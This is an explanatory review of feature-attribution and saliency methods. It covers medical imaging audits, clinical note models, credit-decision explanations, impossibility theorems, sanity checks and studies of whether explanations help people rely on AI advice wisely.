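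Blanking out part of a scan would give Sybil an image unlike any real one, so the researchers trained a generative model to replace a chosen region with realistic content, such as healthy lung tissue in place of a nodule (a small growth that may or may not be cancer). To test the realism, they asked two radiologists to tell 20 pieces of real tissue from 20 generated ones. The radiologists identified 57% correctly, which was not statistically different from guessing, although a test with 40 samples could miss a modest ability to tell them apart.

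The researchers then calculated Shapley values for the nodules, counting a replaced nodule as absent. To look for other influences, they replaced the regions that Sybil's attention mechanism weighted most heavily, so they did not have to guess where a shortcut might be.

Some of these regions were outside the patient's body. In one scan, the most influential region contained what looked like the metal snaps of a hospital gown, pressed between the patient's skin and the scanner table. In a scan of a patient without cancer, two electrodes for monitoring the heart accounted for 50% of the predicted risk. For example, if the prediction had been 8%, replacing both electrodes would have lowered it to 4%. Sobieski and colleagues think that Sybil may have learned to associate electrodes with critical illness.

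Even a correct prediction can have a doubtful basis. Sybil gave one patient with cancer a high risk score, but the malignant nodules contributed almost nothing to the score. An accuracy test would count the prediction as a success. The nodules' small contribution may not be a fault, since signs elsewhere in the lungs, such as emphysema, also indicate a higher risk of cancer. But a radiologist who assumed that Sybil had found the nodules would be mistaken.

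The influence of gown snaps and electrodes on Sybil is good evidence that attribution can reveal faults nobody had thought to test for. Researchers had already tested Sybil at other sites without reporting this influence, so another test of overall accuracy would probably not have exposed it. Now that it is known, a hospital could compare Sybil's errors on patients with and without electrodes.

How much harm these faults do is less clear. Sobieski and colleagues describe individual scans, and halving a small predicted risk might not change a patient's care. To check that Sybil did not react to every replacement, they altered random regions inside the lungs, which had almost no effect. That check does not show how Sybil reacts to random changes outside the body.

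The researchers also inserted nodules into scans to test whether their position mattered. They tried about 900 positions for each of the 240 combinations of 20 nodules and 12 scans. Sybil correctly responded more strongly in the upper parts of the lungs, where nodules are more often malignant. But its response to malignant nodules weakened near the outer edge of the lung, where the most common type of lung cancer usually starts.

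Distance from the edge explained only 7% of the variation in Sybil's response. This rose to 46% when the analysis allowed the effect to differ between nodules, so the weakness is much greater for some nodules than for others. An outcome test could detect the weakness by comparing how often Sybil misses cancers near the edge and deeper in the lung, but it would need many patients with confirmed cancers in known positions. Inserting nodules revealed the weakness without the wait for those patients. This supports the claim that attribution detects faults earlier, although the method is closer to a test with altered inputs than to an ordinary heat map.

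### Discharge notes

Hospitals can plan their beds better if they know which patients will go home the next day. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, trained a language model to predict this from the notes of 1,956 spine surgery cases at one American medical centre. In 438 of them, the patient went home the day after surgery.

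The researchers had already used the notes' timestamps to exclude information written too late. But doctors often record their plans before a patient leaves, such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow". SHAP showed that words such as "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc" were among the strongest contributors to predictions that a patient would go home. The team replaced these words with a blank marker in the training notes, left the test notes unchanged, and retrained the model.

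| Measure on the test notes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Share of next-day discharges the model caught | 68% | 57% |
| Share of its discharge predictions that were right | 61% | 66% |
| Brier score | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of discharge and the outcome, counted as 1 for a discharge and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. If the model gives a 90% chance of discharge to a patient who stays, the squared difference is 0.81. The retrained model thus gave more accurate probabilities but missed more discharges.

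Attribution located words that the model relied on, but it did not reveal an unsuspected shortcut. Cho and colleagues masked a word only if it had a high SHAP value and was on a list of discharge-related terms they had drawn up beforehand. Without SHAP, they could have removed the listed words from some test notes and measured how the predictions changed. They also did not compare their method with masking random words, so the better probabilities may not have come from removing these particular words.

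A test at a second hospital might have missed the problem, because doctors elsewhere also write "home tomorrow" in their notes. The model could be accurate there and still give staff no information beyond what a doctor had already decided, as Epic's sepsis model may have done. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a bed manager might welcome a system that collects doctors' plans from hundreds of notes. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that some of the words they masked may reflect legitimate planning.

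### The dashboard brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a similar problem in driving. Developers can train a driving system to imitate people by showing it recorded camera images and the driver's actions. Suppose the images include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. People usually keep braking for a second or more, so when the light is on in one image, it is a strong sign that the driver will also be braking in the next.

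A system that relies on the car's brake light would do well on recordings held back for testing. When the system controls a car, however, the light comes on only after the system has braked. If a pedestrian steps into the road, the system doesn't brake because the light is off.

The brake light was an illustration, but the researchers demonstrated the same effect in video games. They trained systems to imitate a player, and the systems played worse when the player's previous action was printed on the screen.

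A few minutes in a simulator would reveal this fault without a second site, because the car wouldn't brake when it should. A saliency map could reveal it slightly earlier, before anyone had built a simulator, by highlighting the light in the recordings. De Haan and colleagues repaired the fault without attribution. They trained a system that could work with different inputs hidden, then found out which inputs to keep by letting it act or by asking an expert what to do.

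### When nobody suspects the shortcut

In these cases, researchers were looking for faults and knew their models well. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether attribution would help someone who did not know what the fault was.

The researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In the training images of one class, they added a shortcut the network could learn, which was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images switched more than 85% of its predictions to that class, and as sound if it switched fewer than 10%. This let them identify which models relied on the shortcut without depending on the attribution methods they were testing.

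When the tag was in the image, heat maps from the faulty models usually highlighted it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for two random ones. For hand X-rays, the four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81.

But the sound models' maps also highlighted the tag, with scores between 0.46 and 0.61, even though it had little effect on those models' predictions. An engineer therefore could not conclude from a highlighted tag that the model relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

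Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. Answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people the researchers hadn't warned about possible shortcuts, those who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a median score of 4, while those who also saw heat maps gave it a median of 3.

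The heat maps made people more hesitant about the faulty model without lowering the median score for the sound one, which stayed at 4. But a score of 3 is not a rejection, and a warning did not help people with heat maps do better. The only group that rejected the faulty model had both a warning and a different kind of explanation, which measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user names. This is strong evidence that people can't be expected to notice unsuspected shortcuts by looking at heat maps.

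Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the information may be in the heat maps even if people cannot see it. They replaced the human judge with a second network, trained to tell faulty models from sound ones by their maps. For each of three planted shortcuts, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on simple drawings of shapes. The second network learned from 70 models of each kind and judged maps from the other 60.

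It was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for random noise across the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. Even on images without the shortcut, its accuracy was 84% to 90% if the image belonged to the class in which the researchers had planted the shortcut, but only 59% to 69% otherwise. Lists of the training examples that most influenced a prediction were more revealing than heat maps, with an overall accuracy of 80% to 89%.

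A hospital could not easily copy this method. It has one model with an unknown fault, whereas the second network learned from 140 models that the researchers had deliberately made faulty or sound. The network also learned about each shortcut separately, so the experiment doesn't show that it would recognise a new kind of shortcut. The two studies are compatible, because heat maps can differ between faulty and sound models even though a person who sees maps from only one model may be unable to tell whether it is faulty.

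### Searching many maps automatically

Software can look for patterns across thousands of maps, too many for a person to examine. An early method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), makes a heat map for every image, compares each pair of maps, and groups similar ones. A person then looks at a few examples from each group. The maps that highlight the scanner mark in the corner of the film would form one group, so a radiologist could notice the problem without going through all 2,000 maps. In 2019 SpRAy's developers reported a model that recognised horses partly by a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs.

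*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy under harder conditions, with little data and few images that broke the link between the shortcut and the answer. SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex or these exceptions were very rare. This limitation is serious because a developer most needs help when the test data contain almost no exceptions.

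In the same study, correction methods based on explanations generally did better than other methods. The most consistent one added altered images to the training data so that the shortcut no longer predicted the answer. These results support using explanations to correct a known shortcut more than using them to discover one.

Newer methods give the software more guidance. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect fluid around the lungs. The training data had 4,975 X-rays of women with fluid and 4,975 of men without it, but only 25 of women without it and 25 of men with it. They also trained one model to predict the patient's sex and another to detect the fluid from balanced data. They then ranked the image regions by importance to each model.

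If the first model's ranking resembles the sex model's more than the balanced model can account for, the first model is probably using signs of the patient's sex. The correlation measuring this was between 0.76 and 0.92 for chest X-rays, and it fell towards zero as the researchers made the first model's training data more balanced. However, comparing accuracy for men and women with and without the condition had already exposed the fault. That comparison required only a balanced test set with each patient's sex recorded, not a second site.

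The rankings also gave information about where the shortcut was. Averaging over a whole collection can hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore sorted individual images into groups with similar maps. On chest X-rays, the regions linked to the patient's sex lay mostly around the breast shadow or below the lungs, while those linked to the disease lay in the lungs.

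The groups also helped to find errors. The software learned from labelled images which groups had high error rates, then picked out the riskiest 20% of new images. These contained much more than 20% of the model's errors, so an auditor with time to check only some images could start with them.

The researchers then covered the regions that their method had linked to the shortcut. If the method had located the shortcut correctly, the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups of patients should have narrowed. The gap narrowed for chest X-rays but widened for images of breast-cancer tissue, where the shortcut was the medical centre that supplied the image. Differences between centres, such as stain colour, can affect a whole image, so covering part of it may not remove them. Covering regions also makes an image unnatural, so the researchers do not treat this test as conclusive.

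Both methods require an auditor to name a possible shortcut, such as sex or medical centre, and to have it recorded for enough images. SpRAy does not, but a person still has to interpret each group of heat maps and can get it wrong. Schirris and colleagues tested a published explanation of a model that predicts the risk from bowel cancer using microscope images. According to the explanation, well-organised tissue lowered the predicted risk. When the researchers moved the model's field of view to include healthy glands, which are well organised, the predicted risk rose. The heat map correctly highlighted the glands, but the researchers had to change the input to find out that the explanation was wrong about the glands' effect.

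## Do attributions report what the model used?

### Changing the reference applicant

Even an exact attribution depends on the reference input. The loan model from earlier predicts a 34% risk of default for an applicant with missed payments and a short credit history. If the reference applicant has neither problem, the attribution assigns 16 points of that risk to the missed payments and 8 to the short history.

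Suppose the analyst instead picks a reference applicant who has missed payments but a long history. The model predicts 22% for her. Both applicants have missed payments, so switching that feature changes nothing. Switching the history raises the risk from 22% to 34%. The attribution for missed payments falls from 16 points to 0, and the attribution for short history rises from 8 to 12. The short history is now the leading reason, although the model and the applicant being explained are the same.

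| Reference applicant | Her predicted risk | Missed payments | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments, long history | 10% | 16 points | 8 points |
| Missed payments, long history | 22% | 0 points | 12 points |
| No missed payments, short history | 14% | 20 points | 0 points |

Every row is a correct answer to a different question. The values 16 and 8 explain why the applicant's risk is 34% instead of 10%, while 0 and 12 explain why it is 34% instead of 22%.

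Averaging over many reference applicants still requires choosing which applicants to include. If they all have a long history and a share $q$ of them have missed payments, missed payments get $16(1-q)$ points and the short history gets $8 + 4q$. The two are equal at $q = 0.4$, and above that the short history becomes the leading reason.

A refusal letter that gives "the main reason" is therefore incomplete unless the lender also states whom it compared the applicant with. This matters in the United States, where lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. With a cut-off at 20%, an applicant told that her short history was the main reason might spend years building a longer one, although only clearing her missed payments would get her the loan.

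In that case the lender measured her against someone it would also have refused. It could avoid this by using only approved applicants as references, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) does. But with a 25% cut-off, the lender would approve all three reference applicants in the table, and the leading reason would still depend on which one the analyst picked. The paper chooses among approved applicants in two ways and acknowledges that neither follows from the Shapley formula.

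*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) considers other references a lender could use, such as typical values like medians, or the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant. The nearest point shows the applicant the smallest change that would be enough, but it differs between applicants, which is hard to explain to customers. It also assumes that the applicant can improve every feature equally easily. *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (2018) found that an applicant's attributions varied much less, though they still varied, when all the references lay on the boundary between approval and refusal.

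Some software uses a reference in which every feature is zero, so attributions can depend on how the data is coded. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a linear model that uses a person's sex. Being male gets an attribution of 0 under one coding and −10 under the opposite one. The −10 suggests that being male lowers the prediction. Both codings give the same attribution when the reference is the average person.

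The analyst also has to choose which output to explain. Suppose she explains the decision itself, coded as 1 for refusal and 0 for approval, and keeps the original reference applicant. With a cut-off at 20%, missed payments receive the entire attribution, because they alone are enough for a refusal and a short history alone is not. With a cut-off at 25%, only the combination leads to a refusal, so each feature receives half. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) similarly finds that the feature that matters most for a predicted probability may not matter most for the decision based on it.

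### The impossibility theorems

People often use an attribution to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Suppose two lenders' models each use only one feature, the share of the credit limit that an applicant has spent. The reference applicant has spent none of her limit, and both models give her a 10% risk. In the first model, the risk rises by 0.4 points for each percentage point of the limit spent. In the second, it rises by 0.6 points for each percentage point until it reaches 40% at half the limit, then falls at the same rate.

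Both models predict a 34% risk for an applicant who has used 60% of her credit limit. The attribution has to account for the whole difference from the reference prediction, so it is 24 percentage points in both cases. If she pays her debt down to 55% of the limit, her predicted risk falls to 32% in the first model but rises to 37% in the second. She cannot learn from the attribution which will happen.

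*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its main theorem applies to SHAP, integrated gradients and any other method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity. Completeness means that the attributions sum to the whole change in the model's output from the reference. Linearity here means that if a model just adds up separate effects, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own effect.

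The theorem also requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that the reference includes values outside the range the user is asking about. Finally, the model must come from a family that includes functions made of straight-line pieces, like those of the two lenders. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the applicant's present value and any attribution, some model has both. Two models can therefore differ in exactly the way the user wants to know about and still have the same attribution. In terms of a test that uses only the attribution, the theorem states that

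$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A test's sensitivity is the lowest probability, across models, that it detects an effect that exists. Its specificity is the lowest probability that it correctly reports no effect. If a test based on attributions has a sensitivity of at least 70% for a model's dependence on a feature, its specificity can be at most 30%, so for some model that does not depend on the feature in the range of interest, it must raise a false alarm at least 70% of the time. Guessing "yes" 70% of the time without looking at the attribution would do as well.

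An attribution of zero can mislead in the same way. In the second lender's model, the risk for an applicant who has spent her whole limit is back to 10%, the same as the reference. Her attribution is zero, even though paying off a little debt would change her risk. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer drug trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the results. Their theorem shows that this inference is unsafe without further assumptions about the model.

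The theorem does not cover every case. For a linear model, attributions correctly show how the output depends on each feature. For very small changes, the gradient, which here is positive for the first lender and negative for the second, gives the right answer. The theorem also does not cover features with only two possible values, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to features with more than a few values.

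The theorem is about the worst case, and the models that developers train in practice might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular (including one on credit approval) and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. They considered changes of up to 10% of the feature's range in either direction.

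SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. On some tabular data, simpler methods such as LIME and the plain gradient did much better, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. The image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, so they are weaker evidence about maps of whole regions, such as the nodule a radiologist would ask about. The tabular results are more worrying for lenders, whose customers want to know how a change in one feature would affect them.

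### Heat maps that follow edges

A saliency map can also fail because it depends too little on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two well-known tests for this. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the image. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the answers. If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change considerably in both tests.

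The plain gradient passed the test because its maps changed when the network's weights were random. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it calculates the gradient, failed because its maps stayed almost the same. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without using any model.

With integrated gradients, the signs of the pixels' values were soon unrelated to the original signs, but the bird in the photograph was still recognizable in the map. The method multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the reference, so the bird's outline can remain visible even if the gradient is noise. An engineer who judged the map by eye could therefore mistake it for a sensible explanation, even though the network had learned nothing.

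Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of these failures came from the choice of images. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, even an untrained network may respond mainly to the object, so similar maps could be correct for the trained and untrained networks. They made images containing both a handwritten digit and a shape, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps differed from an untrained network's.

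Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is mostly example maps, but it shows that guided backpropagation depends on the model in some tasks. They agree that a method whose maps never depend on the model is useless for debugging, but they doubt that passing the randomisation tests is much help in deciding which method to prefer.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond guided backpropagation. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 9,600 photographs. In one version of the data, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so that it was a useful clue. In another, they put it on half of the dogs and half of the cats, and in a third they left it out.

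The networks trained with the useful watermark did rely on it. Their AUROC was 0.92 on new images with the same pattern, but it fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained with the uninformative watermark scored 0.89 on both sets.

The researchers then applied five attribution methods and divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was about 2 when a test image had the watermark and about 1 when it did not, whichever data the network had learned from. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been useful or uninformative during training explained only 2% to 3%. An edge detector also highlighted the watermark.

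This weakens a well-known success for attribution, the discovery that a model recognised horses partly by a copyright tag. The model may well have relied on the tag, but a heat map that highlights a conspicuous tag is poor evidence of this if the method would also highlight it for a model that had learned nothing from it. This also fits the earlier experiment with hospital tags on X-rays, where the maps highlighted the tag even for sound models.

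Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mostly reflect how much a feature stands out in the image. Their experiment is weaker evidence about whether attributions report what the model used, because a model can use a feature that is uninformative about the answer by itself. Suppose the brightness of a patient's lung on a scan is a disease signal plus the scanner's exposure, and the brightness of the background is the exposure alone. A good model subtracts the background from the lung. If the exposure is 5, the signal is 3 and the reference is a black image, the lung gets an attribution of 8 and the background gets −5. The model uses the background even though it has no connection with the disease.

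A network trained with the uninformative watermark may likewise use it to correct the pixels underneath. The watermark also affected the networks trained without any watermark, whose AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on test images where it was more common on dogs. Some of the importance that the maps gave the watermark may therefore have reflected what the networks used.

This cannot easily explain what happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with the brightness scale reversed, so that dark pixels had high values. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about equally accurate, but for several methods the watermark now lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it. For integrated gradients, this may be partly because the usual all-zero reference is a black image on the normal scale and a white one on the reversed scale. The study covered one common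 type of network with each method at its default settings, so other networks or settings might give better maps.

### Five methods and five online courses

Attribution methods can also disagree about the same prediction. A school that predicts which students will fail may get different answers about what to help them with, depending on the method it uses. Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Explainers*, compared five methods on five online courses from EPFL, a Swiss university. For each course, they trained a separate neural network to predict whether a student would pass, using 42 weekly measures of behaviour, such as time spent on videos and quizzes. They used each method to explain the predictions for 100 students per course.

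Three of the methods were LIME and two ways of estimating SHAP values. The other two, DiCE and CEM, search for altered versions of a student's data. DiCE looks for small changes that would reverse the prediction, and CEM looks for features that must be absent for the prediction to stay the same. The researchers converted all the results into importance scores between 0 and 1.

The scores grouped by method instead of by course, so the choice of method affected them more than the course and its students did. In one signal-processing course, the methods' top-five feature lists contained 13 different features in total. LIME gave high importance to a few features in the second half of the course, whereas CEM also gave weight to the first weeks. A teacher relying on LIME might wait until halfway through the course to intervene, while one relying on CEM might contact students in the first week.

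The two SHAP methods agreed closely, as they should, since both estimate the same quantity. DiCE's scores were also close to theirs. LIME's scores differed most from the rest.

Disagreement between methods does not show which one is right, so Swamy and colleagues checked them against the structure of the signal-processing course. They trained new networks to predict students' results on a single week's assignment, and expected a good explanation to highlight work from the weeks that taught the necessary skills. For week 5, all three methods they tested gave some weight to week 4, which covers a prerequisite. For week 9, which builds on weeks 5 and 6, the results were mixed, and LIME did not detect the connection.

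This tests whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful. The networks were given only data on students' behaviour, and may have predicted week 9 well from recent activity without using the earlier weeks. If so, LIME's explanation could be correct. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may not have used the prerequisites.

Some disagreement is also expected because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey report an earlier comparison of six methods, which found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between methods often treated as interchangeable (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). They argue that a difference between two methods reveals a fault only if both explain the same output with the same reference, features and way of altering the input. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) notes that even a single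 method can give different explanations when its settings change.

Attributions can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of 93,510 comparisons, the two models did not share all of their top three features by SHAP value, and in 8.0% they shared none. In census data, sex could be among the top three for one type of model but not for another, so an auditor might suspect discrimination in only one of them. Both attributions may be correct, because two models can reach the same prediction in different ways.

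The owner of a model can also make its attributions look innocent.

### Choosing the question before the method

Defenders of attribution reply that many of these failures come from applying a method before deciding what to ask. A lender could decide in advance to explain the predicted risk, compare each refused applicant with the typical approved applicant, and treat missed payments as one feature. For a driving system, Zuo and colleagues suggest asking why it chose one action over another, such as braking instead of changing lanes.

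The question also needs to specify how features are grouped. If a lender combines several facts about credit cards into one feature, it cannot tell from a high attribution whether the problem is a high balance or a low limit. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* shows that a group's Shapley value generally differs from the sum of the values for the separate facts, so the lender cannot calculate it by adding them up. With six groups, the lender can calculate the exact values from $2^6 = 64$ runs of the model for each reference.

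Fixing these choices removes disagreement that arises because analysts answered different questions. It also prevents a lender from trying several references and reporting whichever reason it prefers. The impossibility theorems still apply to any reference that meets their conditions, however early the lender chose it. Fixing the choices also does not make a saliency map depend more on the model.

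### Changing the input

The most direct way to find out what would happen if a feature changed is to change it and run the model again. For the applicant who has spent 60% of her credit limit, one extra run at 55% would show whether paying off some debt lowers her predicted risk. An engineer can replace a watermark with ordinary background and see whether the prediction changes, much as the researchers who audited Sybil replaced electrodes on CT scans.

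Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs such a check needs. Suppose a model's output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in a feature. A tester tries $n$ random values of the feature within a distance $\delta$, looking for an effect of at least $\varepsilon$. She never raises a false alarm, and she detects a real effect with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

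With $L = 1$, a 5% change in the feature and an effect of 1%, the fraction is 0.4, so five runs detect the effect with a probability of $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92%. But for ten features that can vary together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, a probability above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs. A lender with a few features could easily do enough runs, but a developer working with whole camera images would need to know which part of the image to test.

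Researchers can change the input to answer questions that the theorems show they cannot answer from an attribution alone. They can also detect when a map highlights a conspicuous object that has no effect on the output. But changing features one at a time can miss joint effects. If a lender refuses anyone who has either missed payments or an unpaid court debt, an applicant with both will still be refused when only one is removed. Zuo and colleagues criticise perturbation saliency for ignoring such combinations.

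The tester must also choose what replaces the original feature, since a black patch can itself affect a network. Zuo and colleagues tried several replacements for hidden parts of video-game images, and the game's background worked best.

### Models whose behaviour is known

Before relying on attribution software, a developer can test it on a model whose behaviour she knows. With the loan formula $10 + 16m + 8h$, if an applicant has both missed payments and a short history and the reference applicant has neither, software that estimates Shapley values must return 16 points for the missed payments and 8 for the short history. If it doesn't, it has a programming error or is using too few samples. For image networks, she can build a task like Yona and Greenfeld's, in which only one of two objects determines the right answer.

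Such tests can rule out methods that ignore the model or estimate their values badly. They could also have settled the question the online-course study left open. Swamy and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with simpler models whose important features are known. The tests cannot show which reference applicant a lender should use, because the software would give a correct answer for each.

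A method that works on a simple test model may still fail on the much larger network in a car or hospital. A test can also be too easy to pass. Clark and colleagues warn that if researchers insert a bright artificial lesion into a scan, a method that merely highlights bright objects will appear to have found what the model used. They recommend inserting features that blend into the rest of the image instead.

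## Do people rely on a system more wisely when shown the features?

A developer can test whether an attribution is accurate without involving the people who will use it. To find out whether it helps a doctor or loan officer make better decisions, researchers have to compare the decisions people make using the system with and without explanations.

In 2016 the American defence research agency DARPA launched a programme that made explainable AI an organised field. Its central objective was users' trust, according to Afroogh and colleagues. But people can trust a system more without making better decisions.

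### More acceptance, the same number of correct decisions

Suppose a bank employee decides on 100 loan applications with help from a system that recommends approving or refusing each one. The system is right in 80 cases. When she rejects a recommendation, she does the opposite, so she decides correctly whenever she rejects a wrong one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
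| Right advice accepted (correct decision) | 70 | 76 |
| Right advice rejected (mistake) | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong advice accepted (mistake) | 8 | 14 |
| Wrong advice rejected (correct decision) | 12 | 6 |
| Total advice accepted | 78 | 90 |
| Total correct decisions | 82 | 82 |

With explanations, she accepts 90 recommendations instead of 78, and she would probably report more trust on a questionnaire. But she accepts six more correct recommendations and six more wrong ones, so she still makes 82 correct decisions.

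Let $p$ be the share of the system's advice that is right. Let $\Delta r$ be the change in how often she accepts right advice, and $\Delta w$ the change in how often she accepts wrong advice. Her accuracy then changes by

$$p\,\Delta r - (1-p)\,\Delta w.$$

The user's acceptance of right advice rises from 87.5% to 95%, and her acceptance of wrong advice rises from 40% to 70%. The system is right 80% of the time, so her overall accuracy changes by 0.8 × 7.5 − 0.2 × 30 = 0 percentage points, even though she catches half as many of the system's errors as before. Researchers therefore need to report the two acceptance rates separately.

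An experiment that includes only correct advice cannot detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct diagnostic advice, and it acknowledges that agreeing with incorrect advice has different implications. If the bank employee had received only the 80 right recommendations, her accuracy would have risen from 87.5% to 95%, and the explanations would have appeared to help.

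### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether image-based explanations protect clinicians from a model that is systematically wrong. Doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

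Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations than when they worked without AI, though that gain includes the effect of the predictions themselves. When they saw a systematically biased model's predictions, their accuracy fell by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased predictions improved accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant and still left clinicians about 9 points less accurate than without AI.

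The trial is better evidence about reliance than a questionnaire would be, because it measured decisions instead of trust and included wrong advice. Its main limitation is that the clinicians read descriptions and could not examine a patient or order another test. Image explanations also cannot show every kind of bias. If a model overestimated the risk of pneumonia in older patients, a heat map would highlight part of the X-ray but would not show that age had affected the estimate.

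A smaller experiment separated the effect of the prediction from that of the saliency map. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research on clinicians, describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a model's prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map added. The last increase was not statistically significant and amounted to only one more correct reading in 125.

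The same review rated only eight studies, about 16% of the total, as having a low risk of bias. Some of these measured only opinions. In one, 97 clinicians gave a type of heat map high ratings for trust and understandability, but the researchers did not test whether it improved the clinicians' diagnoses.

Explanations might still help doctors judge when to doubt a model. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, then looked again with the model's help. When the model was wrong, their confidence fell by an average of 0.154 if they saw which areas of the face it had used, compared with 0.056 if they saw only its prediction. When it was right, their confidence rose by 0.409 with explanations and 0.296 without. Both differences favor explanations, but the uncertainty was large and the researchers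 say they need more participants to confirm the effect.

### Insulin doses in Shanghai

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that explains treatment recommendations rather than diagnoses. The model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai has used it since December 2022. A doctor can click on a recommended dose to see the ten factors that mattered most.

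The explanations use a variant of Shapley values that reports the joint effect of two features separately from their individual effects. In the earlier loan example, it would give 12 points to missed payments, 4 to a short history and 8 to the combination, instead of dividing those 8 points equally between the two features.

Junior clinicians chose doses significantly more accurately with the system's help, while senior clinicians' accuracy barely changed. Both groups reported more confidence. The senior clinicians are a real-world counterpart to the bank employee with extra trust, since they felt surer without deciding much better. The junior clinicians might have improved even if they had seen only the recommended dose, without the reasons.

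He and colleagues also built medical knowledge into the explanations. After three experts reviewed early versions, the team added constraints that penalised explanations contradicting clinical guidelines. The constraints made the explanations agree better with what experts expected, but they could also make a fault harder to see. If the model relied on something medically absurd, the constraints would push the explanation towards a more sensible reason, and a doctor might accept a bad dose because the reasons looked familiar.

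### Confidence rose, accuracy didn't

Outside medicine, researchers can give many people the same task and control when the AI is wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first had 27 master's students solve visual puzzles. Each puzzle showed eight panels that followed a pattern, and students chose the missing ninth from eight options.

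Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. They could change their answer each time, and they earned money for each correct one. The explanation was a heat map in one part of the experiment and text written by an LLM in the other.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

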